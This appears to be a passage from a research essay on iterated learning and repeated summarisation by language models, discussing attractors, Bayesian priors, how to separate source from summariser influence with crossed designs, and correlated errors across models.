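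The endpoint of such a chain still depends on its source. The average number of heads stays the same from step to step, so a chain that starts with seven heads ends at all heads with probability 0.7, and one that starts with three does so with probability 0.3. If half the chains start with each, the endpoint provides about 0.12 bits of information about the start. A histogram of the endpoints would show two equal peaks at the extremes and could easily be mistaken for a prior.

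Cui and Yu therefore repeated the coin task with six models, varying the starting number of heads from 0 to 10. GPT-4o-mini's endpoints depended on the starting number just as simple scaling predicts, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and none of the three had results concentrated at both extremes. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which lets a chain leave all tails but not all heads, rather than to any belief in two-headed coins. In the lifespan task, all the models reached similar distributions whatever the start.

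They did not test GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a real prior. We can't tell whether it does without runs from different starting points, analysed separately.

### Chains that settle somewhere else

The proof depends on learners drawing their hypotheses at random from the posterior. Suppose the villagers instead always adopt the more probable pier. Someone who hears "south" is 79% sure of the south pier, so everyone believes what they hear. Mishearing is equally common in both directions, so in the long run half the people believe in each pier. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, any prior between 50% and 90% for the north pier gives the same even split. The first speaker's influence still fades, though more slowly, with 0.8 of it remaining after each pass.

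This example shows a gap in Cui and Yu's test. They treat reaching the same distribution from every starting point as a sign that a model is sampling. They concede that a deterministic learner could also pass, but argue from their experiments that one that passes usually has a prior. The villagers do have a prior, but it can't be seen in the result.

The same kind of learner can also exaggerate a prior. Suppose the wind drowns out half the messages. A person who hears nothing picks the north pier, however slight their preference for it. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give a long-run share of 92% for the north pier, whether the prior is 51% or 89%. Villagers who instead chose at random, weighted by their posterior, would settle at the prior itself, 51% or 89%.

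Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this effect to explain how weak biases in individual learners can produce features that nearly all languages share. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages, which limits what can be inferred about the bias from the languages. Similarly, a sentence that ends 92% of chains might result from a preference too slight to detect in any single summary.

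These learners exaggerate less when they hear more. If each villager gets two independent messages instead of one, fewer are left without evidence, and for a prior of 51% the share falls from 92% to 87%. This fits the general pattern that Navarro, Perfors and colleagues describe in *When extremists win*, that less data leads to more exaggeration.

Their own work concerns chains of learners with different priors. In four simulation studies and an experiment, they found that the learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate effect, so such a chain does not simply settle at the average of the learners' priors. Suppose half the people in the village have no preference between the piers and the other half are 99% sure of the north pier, with the two kinds mixed at random along the chain. The average prior for the north pier is 74.5%, but the chain settles at 85% because the people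 who are nearly certain overwrite the message far more often. Their answer amounts to a fresh draw from their own prior 93% of the time, compared with 36% for those without a preference, who let the message guide them.

Navarro and colleagues conclude that iterated learning cannot be used to measure priors when individual differences are large. They also mention earlier work in which learners talk about things around them, so the outcome depends on those things as well as on the prior.

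In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) changed what passes between learners. Each learner observes something new about the world, then sends its whole posterior to the next learner, who uses it as a prior. In the main simulation, each observation is a single draw from three outcomes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The channel between learners can carry only a limited number of bits, and the simulation uses the channel that distorts beliefs least on average within that limit.

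With communication limits below about 7 bits, later generations had less accurate beliefs than the first and never recovered. With limits from 7.5 to 10 bits, many chains got worse, then better, and then stopped improving. With limits above 10 bits, chains did almost as well as with perfect communication.

In the extreme case, where the channel carries no information, nearly every learner ends up with the same fairly confident belief that the three outcomes are equally likely. The first learner's prior was uniform, with no such confidence, so this belief comes from the channel. A tight length limit might similarly push summaries towards a default that differs from what the model would otherwise expect. However, the set-up is more like an agent that keeps adding new material to its summary than a pure chain, in which nothing new arrives to correct the errors.

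### Does a summariser behave like a Bayesian learner?

Perez and colleagues did not want to assume that language models have priors in the way that people do, an assumption they consider potentially problematic. Partly for this reason, they defined an attractor as the value that their fitted rule leaves unchanged. This definition works for any system that turns one text into another but, unlike the Bayesian account, does not predict where the attractor will lie.

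Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including limits on memory and experience with other kinds of data. A summariser's prior would then include the effects of its prompt, its length limit and its training data, which may reflect the world. It is much less clear that each summary involves a draw from a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths call this the key assumption of their method. They cite research that interprets a model's use of its prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, but say that the exact relationship needs more work.

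Greedy decoding breaks the assumption, and GPT-4o-mini's coin predictions suggest that sampling words at random is not enough to satisfy it. A single summariser has the same prior at every step, so the problem of mixed learners arises only in chains that alternate between models or prompts.

A summariser also treats missing details differently from a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner who read "A ferry arrived late" would draw a complete hypothesis about the event and then write a new report, perhaps with a plausible ship name. Over many steps, likely names would replace the original one. A summariser that follows its instructions adds nothing, so once the name is dropped, it stays missing. For such details, the chain may lose information from the source without replacing it with information from the prior. The Bayesian account fits better where the model rewords or invents.

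A model that alternates strictly between two texts can't be a Bayesian sampler. After reading a text, a Bayesian sampler draws a hypothesis that could have produced it, so it always has some chance of producing the same text again. Qwen2.5-7B did alternate this way when it was told to rephrase a sentence and kept swapping "begin" and "start". The instruction probably explains the cycle, because returning the sentence unchanged would have disobeyed it. A summariser has no such reason to change a text that is already short enough.

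Long sampled chains allow a finer test. Once a chain of Bayesian samplers has settled, the probability of finding text A followed by text B is

Σ P(h) P(A | h) P(B | h),

summed over all hypotheses. Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the chain must move from A to B as often as from B to A. The same holds for classes of texts, which makes it possible to count. Equal counts would not prove that the summariser is Bayesian, because other random processes share the property. But if chains regularly went from ferries to trains to buses and back to ferries, and seldom the other way round, their long-run distribution would not be a prior in Griffiths and Kalish's sense, even if every trace of the source had gone.

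## Whether one shared endpoint shows that the summariser's bias dominates

Suppose an experimenter runs repeated summarisation on a ferry report, a school budget, a recipe and 97 other texts, and every chain ends in "There was a problem, but people dealt with it." It is natural to conclude that the summariser has imposed its own habits on all of them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The 100 sources differ from one another in content.
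2. Their chains all end in the same endpoint, under a matching rule fine enough to separate endpoints with different meanings.
3. So the endpoint gives no information about which of the 100 sources a chain began with.
4. So, within this set, the summariser determines the endpoint and the choice of source makes no difference.
5. So the summariser's bias dominates.

Step 3 follows from step 2 because an endpoint that never varies has no entropy, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. Step 4 also follows, since swapping any source in the set for another gives the same result. Both steps depend on a fine enough matching rule. If the rule compared only subject areas, the 50 machine-learning abstracts that Wu and colleagues revised would all share one endpoint. Yet when Gemini 3.5 Flash compared ten of the final versions with their originals, it gave all ten full marks for technical fidelity.

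Step 5 claims much more, because it suggests that the model has a fault that would affect other texts and other uses. That conclusion requires several conditions, none of which the experiment establishes. The model, rather than its prompt or length limit, must cause the shared endpoint, and even a single summary must not depend on its source. The sources must have nothing in common that the endpoint could reflect. Whatever replaced their content must be a distortion rather than knowledge of the world, and the same must happen with other sources.

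### Model, prompt or length limit

Step 4 attributes the endpoint to the whole summariser, which includes the prompt, the length limit and the decoding settings. With a limit of five words, "There was a problem" may be about the best summary any writer could produce of most of the sources. Repeating the experiment with limits of 10, 30 and 100 words would help to test the limit's effect. If the endpoints begin to differ by source as the limit rises, the short limit caused much of the convergence.

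An effect of the procedure is easily mistaken for a property of the model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes how its author made this mistake for four months. His procedure arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly redraws each one from a language model's probabilities, given the tokens within two places of it. At low temperatures the newline character took over most of the ring, and he measured the temperature at which this began to three decimal places. But adding a single beginning-of-text token to the model's input cut the frozen share of the ring from 74% to 24%, and the effect largely disappeared when the input covered three places in each direction instead of two. Vera Zúñiga attributed the freezing to the procedure, which is slightly too strong a conclusion. GPT-2 Medium did not freeze under the same procedure, so the effect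 also depended on the kind of model.

A later experiment makes the effects of model and prompt seem even harder to separate. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) repeatedly gave a model the last two tokens and took the most probable next one. He started from 96 random pairs of tokens and recorded the share that ended at a fixed point, here a token that repeats forever. He then put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the input at every step.

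| Model | Share ending at a fixed point, no prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 1B | 21% | 98% |
| Minerva 3B | 33% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M (deduplicated) | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 51% | 0% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 57% | 0.5% |

The fragment had opposite effects on different models, and a second fragment from the same source raised Qwen1.5 to 98% while SmolLM stayed at zero. Vera Zúñiga proposed five general explanations, such as a difference between prose and markup, and withdrew each one after testing more models or texts. He concludes that, for this measurement, one can explain only how a particular model behaves with a particular prompt. If the same is true of summarisers, there may be no general answer to whether the model or the prompt caused a shared endpoint.

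Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their paraphrase cycles persisted when they alternated models and prompts. Vera Zúñiga sees no contradiction, because Wang and colleagues' chains followed an instruction at every step and his had none. He suggests that the shared cycles may come from how instruction-tuned models carry out a task. All four of the alternated prompts asked for a paraphrase, so the experiment varied the wording of the task but not the task itself. One way to test his suggestion would be to run the paraphrase chains on base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

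### What a single summary would show

A summariser can keep nearly everything at each step and still bring all its sources to one endpoint, because small losses accumulate over a long chain. Suppose the first summary of the ferry report contains the ferry, the engine and the delay, and a judge can correctly match every first summary to its source. The model's bias is then a concern for the developer of an agent that summarises its own notes fifty times, but not for a person who asks for one summary.

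The experimenter can check this without generating new texts, by running the matching test on the first, fifth and twentieth summaries as well as the last. If the first summary already carries almost no information about its source, that would support the claim that the model ignores what it reads. A slow decline would show only that the loss builds up over repeated steps.

A model can also impose its preferences on style alone. Wu and colleagues say their revision chains move towards a "model-preferred textual equilibrium". At temperature zero, the chains first returned a text unchanged after 2.6 revisions on average. Gemini's ratings for clarity and conciseness both rose to five out of five by the tenth revision, with the technical content intact. A summariser could similarly dominate the style of its endpoints while the source still determined their subject.

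### Content that the sources share

If all 100 sources are accident reports, the shared endpoint "There was an accident" is true of every one. The mutual information between source and endpoint is still zero, because it measures only how well the endpoint distinguishes one source from another, and all the sources have the same endpoint. An experimenter who collected the sources from one newspaper section might not notice what they had in common.

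A simple check is to test whether each source implies the endpoint, and then do the same for a second collection of unrelated texts.

| Sources that imply the endpoint | Unrelated texts that imply it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Few | The endpoint reports something the sources share |
| Nearly all | Nearly all | The endpoint is too vague to distinguish any text |
| Few | Few | The summariser supplied the content |

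The top row does not entirely rule out bias in the summariser. A hundred reports of ferry accidents also share water, passengers and a crew, and the summariser kept the accident. But a summary is supposed to select from true statements, and favouring some of them is a much less serious bias than inventing something.

Editing the sources gives stronger evidence. The experimenter can rewrite each report so that the ferry docks safely and leave the rest unchanged. If the chains now end in "A ferry docked safely", the endpoint depends on the sources, and it didn't vary before because the original reports all described an accident. If they still end in "There was an accident", the endpoint is false of the edited reports, and their shared content can't explain it.

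### Other sources, and the opposite mistake

If all 100 sources reach one endpoint, and they are a random sample, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at most 3% of the population reaches a different one. If that 3% all reached the same other endpoint, the endpoint would carry about 0.19 bits of information about its source, so the zero in step 3 is close to correct for the population as well. The result is no guide to a different population, such as poems or Thai contracts if the sources were English news reports. Even a random map can send 100 sources to one attractor and have many others that those sources never reach.

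Conversely, finding many endpoints does not show that the source has a strong influence if the endpoints depend only on language or genre. Suppose an experimenter collects ten news reports and ten sets of instructions in each of eight languages, for a total of 160 texts. If each combination of language and genre has its own endpoint, the endpoint provides 4 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify a source, even though all ten texts in each group are reduced to the same sentence.

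The summariser preserves language and genre and discards everything else. Someone who had studied only the English news reports would therefore have found a single endpoint and concluded that the summariser's bias dominates, while someone who had studied the whole collection with the same summariser might have concluded that the source does. Describing what the summariser preserves and discards is more useful than either conclusion.

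### Crossing sources with summarisers

To find out how much the endpoint depends on the source and how much on the summariser, an experimenter has to vary both. In a crossed design, every source goes through every summariser, with several replicates of each combination. The two quantities to compare are

I(source; endpoint | summariser), the information about the source in the endpoint when one knows which summariser produced it, and

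I(summariser; endpoint | source), the information about the summariser when one knows the source.

In a simple example, the source text is equally likely to be a ferry report or a budget report, and the summariser is equally likely to be A or B, both of which are deterministic. There are four possible combinations of report and summariser.

| Endpoint varies with | Ferry, A | Budget, A | Ferry, B | Budget, B | Source information (bits) | Summariser information (bits) |
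|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | A ferry was late | Money is short | A ferry was late | Money is short | 1 | 0 |
| Summariser only | There was a problem | There was a problem | People adapted | People adapted | 0 | 1 |
| Both | A ferry was late | Money is short | Passengers waited | Teachers worried | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | There was a problem | There was a problem | There was a problem | There was a problem | 0 | 0 |

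An experimenter who tested only summariser A would see the same result in the second row as in the fourth. The argument at the start of this section used one summariser, so it can't distinguish a tendency specific to that summariser from one common to all summarisers. Two zeros can also arise when endpoints are random, so the design needs replicates.

The two quantities are not shares of a whole. Suppose summariser A ends the ferry report with a warning and the budget report with a reassurance, while B does the reverse. Each quantity is then 1 bit, but the endpoint has only 1 bit of entropy. Knowing only the source or only the summariser doesn't help predict the endpoint, but knowing both determines it. The nine-token prefix had this kind of effect, since it raised some models and lowered others.

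The larger estimate does not necessarily identify the stronger influence, because the numbers of sources and summarisers limit how large each estimate can be. With 100 sources and two summarisers, the source can contribute up to 6.6 bits and the summariser at most 1. Small samples also inflate the two estimates by different amounts. With 50 sources, two summarisers, ten endpoint classes and ten replicates of each combination, the formula for spurious information gives 0.64 bits for the source and 0.32 for the summariser even if every endpoint is random. Shuffling the source labels within each summariser, and the summariser labels within each source, provides a baseline for each estimate.

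Comparing pairs of chains avoids the problem of unequal ceilings. Suppose two replicates reach different endpoints 10% of the time. Changing only the source raises this to 25%, changing only the prompt to 40% and changing only the model to 70%. For those texts, prompts and models, the model has the largest effect. Thirty sources, four models, three prompts and ten replicates would require 3,600 chains, or 180,000 summaries at 50 steps per chain.

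In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a single step. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. They then divided the variance in two properties of the answers among its causes.

| Cause | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
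|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Random variation between runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompt mattered about as much as the model for originality and hardly at all for the number of ideas, so anyone claiming that one factor dominates has to say which property they mean. The figures also depend on which prompts the team included, since some gave the model a creative persona and others only added spelling mistakes. Each provider's default settings count as part of "model", so even this design doesn't isolate the effect of the trained network. The study used only one object, the bottle, so it can't show how much the input matters.

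*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over prompts makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, with the task and answer format held constant. "Summarise in thirty words" and "summarise briefly, in about thirty words" could count as two versions of one prompt. An instruction to keep every number is a different task, so its results should be reported separately.

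A crossed design can also show which measurements describe the model. Vera Zúñiga used his ring of tokens to compare ten models under six versions of the procedure. He took two measurements from the same runs, and both looked precise. The ranking of models by how completely a single token took over was similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. The ranking by how fast a one-token change spread around the ring did not hold even between random seeds.

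### When every summariser agrees

If every summariser brings every source to the same endpoint, the endpoint is not a quirk of one model. Once shared content is ruled out, the agreement could mean either that the models learned something true about the world or that they learned from the same texts. We can't tell which from the agreement alone.

Suppose every model predicts that ferries will be late. Newspapers seldom report ferries that arrive on time, so ten models trained on the same news would make this prediction whether or not ferries were usually late. Their agreement is therefore not evidence either way, and adding an eleventh model trained on much the same web pages would not help.

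A larger debate of the same kind concerns the internal representations of neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites similarities between networks trained on different image collections, between networks trained with different objectives, and even between networks where one was trained on images and the other on text. But it notes that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The comparison between images and text is the most useful here because the training data overlap least. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) relies on it for that reason, but concedes that fully independent training data are unattainable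 for today's large models. It calls separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure an open question.

Shared architecture is a further complication. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, at 0.86 against 0.61 on a common similarity score. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. *Displacement Geometry*, which uses a different measure, reports almost no similarity between untrained networks. The contrast supports the warning about metrics and makes either result alone weak evidence for a claim about reality.

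Some evidence slightly favours shared text as the explanation. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. Words on the same topic often appear near one another in text, so this pattern fits models that have learned which words occur together. The paper does not claim to settle the matter.

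An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the world fixed and changing the data, or the reverse. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) does the first on a small scale. Its world is a set of city coordinates, which seven geometric tasks turn into training data. Networks trained on different tasks represented the same cities in very different ways, and so did networks that differed only in their random seed. A shared world was therefore not enough to produce a shared representation. Even if large models did converge, they might have converged on a good statistical model of their observations, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that.

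Tests with known answers show that models can agree and be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that counts as wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Neither explanation makes the models' errors independent. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no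 public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to almost every question.

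The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which can itself make their errors correlate. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the events. The correlations would be more informative if compared with those between forecasters known to be independent.

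### A census of fixed points

Another approach is to compare models trained on the same text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, also by Vera Zúñiga, applies the same deterministic two-token procedure to 17 publicly available models, again from 96 random starts but without a prefix or prompt.

In the census, a model counts as a funnel if at least 30% of the starts end at a fixed point and at least 30% end at the same token. A model belongs to the class of cycles and wandering if at most 10% of the starts end at a fixed point. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, from seven families and five collections of training text. When Vera Zúñiga repeated the census with new starts, every model stayed in its class, and 15 of the 17 kept the same most common endpoint.

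The most informative comparison is among models trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. The newline character was the most common endpoint for several of them.

| Model | Starts ending at the newline | Starts ending at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia 410M | 45% | 46% |
| RWKV 169M | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 59% | 4% |

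All five models favour the newline token, but only in the Pythia models do sequences stay on it. In the others, a newline leads to something else. Size does not explain the difference, because Pythia remained a funnel from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo never became one between 125 million and 2.7 billion. The broad type of architecture does not explain it either, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the sequences go, and that something else about the model, which he has not identified, determines whether they stay there.

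The first half of that suggestion needs more support. Of the 11 Pile-trained models in his two main comparisons, seven favoured the newline, and four of those seven were Pythia models of different sizes. The other four models favoured "time", "first", "side" and "The". Newlines are common in nearly any collection of text, so models trained on other data might favour them too. A version of Pythia 410M trained on The Pile with near-duplicates removed was still a funnel with the same endpoint, but its training made about one and a half passes through the smaller collection, which restored some of the repetition. Vera Zúñiga says that comparing finished models cannot refute experiments that change the training data and retrain.

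None of this carries over directly to summarisation, because the procedure gives the model two tokens and no instruction, whereas a summariser reads a whole text and a prompt. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, four of the six models he tested had no fixed points left. But the distinction between reaching an endpoint and staying there still applies. Two summarisers might both produce "There was a problem", after which one keeps repeating it and the other moves on. An experimenter who compared them at a single step could report a shared attractor that only one of them has.

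### The best case for each reading

The best evidence that a summariser has its own bias comes from properties that no fact about the world could explain. Length is one example, since nothing about the world requires a paraphrase to grow or shrink. When Perez and colleagues gave different models the same texts and instructions, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 tended to make texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. They also found that the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B moved towards shorter and more difficult texts than the base versions did. Each tuned model had learned from the same original training data as its base version, so this difference is hard to attribute to knowledge of the world. The difference was much less clear for toxicity and positivity.

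These tendencies in length and difficulty fall well short of a single endpoint for every source. A convincing case for the full claim might start with sources reporting that ferries arrived on time, and first summaries that keep that fact. One model's chains would still all end in "A ferry arrived late", under several prompts and a generous length limit, while another model's chains would preserve the on-time arrivals. The endpoint would then be false, specific to one model and absent from the first summary, so it would be reasonable to say that the model's bias had dominated in those long chains.

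The case for world structure starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis. A summariser with no particular bias towards delays might still keep the late ferry, because the delay affects the passengers, the timetable and the operator, while the colour of the hull affects almost nothing. Erik and colleagues cite examples of agreement between different minds that shared text can't explain. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, acquired concepts that human players use. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but these neurons form pinwheel patterns in some animals and not in others, so the agreement is incomplete.

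On this account, though, a summariser that keeps the most important facts should reduce a ferry report and a school budget to different sentences, because those facts differ. World structure therefore predicts that endpoints will vary with the source but not with the summariser. A single endpoint for very different sources is evidence against it, unless the sources share some important fact. Even if endpoints did vary as predicted, shared training data could also explain the result. Testing chains of human summarisers could not fully rule out that explanation, because language models learned what a summary looks like from summaries that people wrote.
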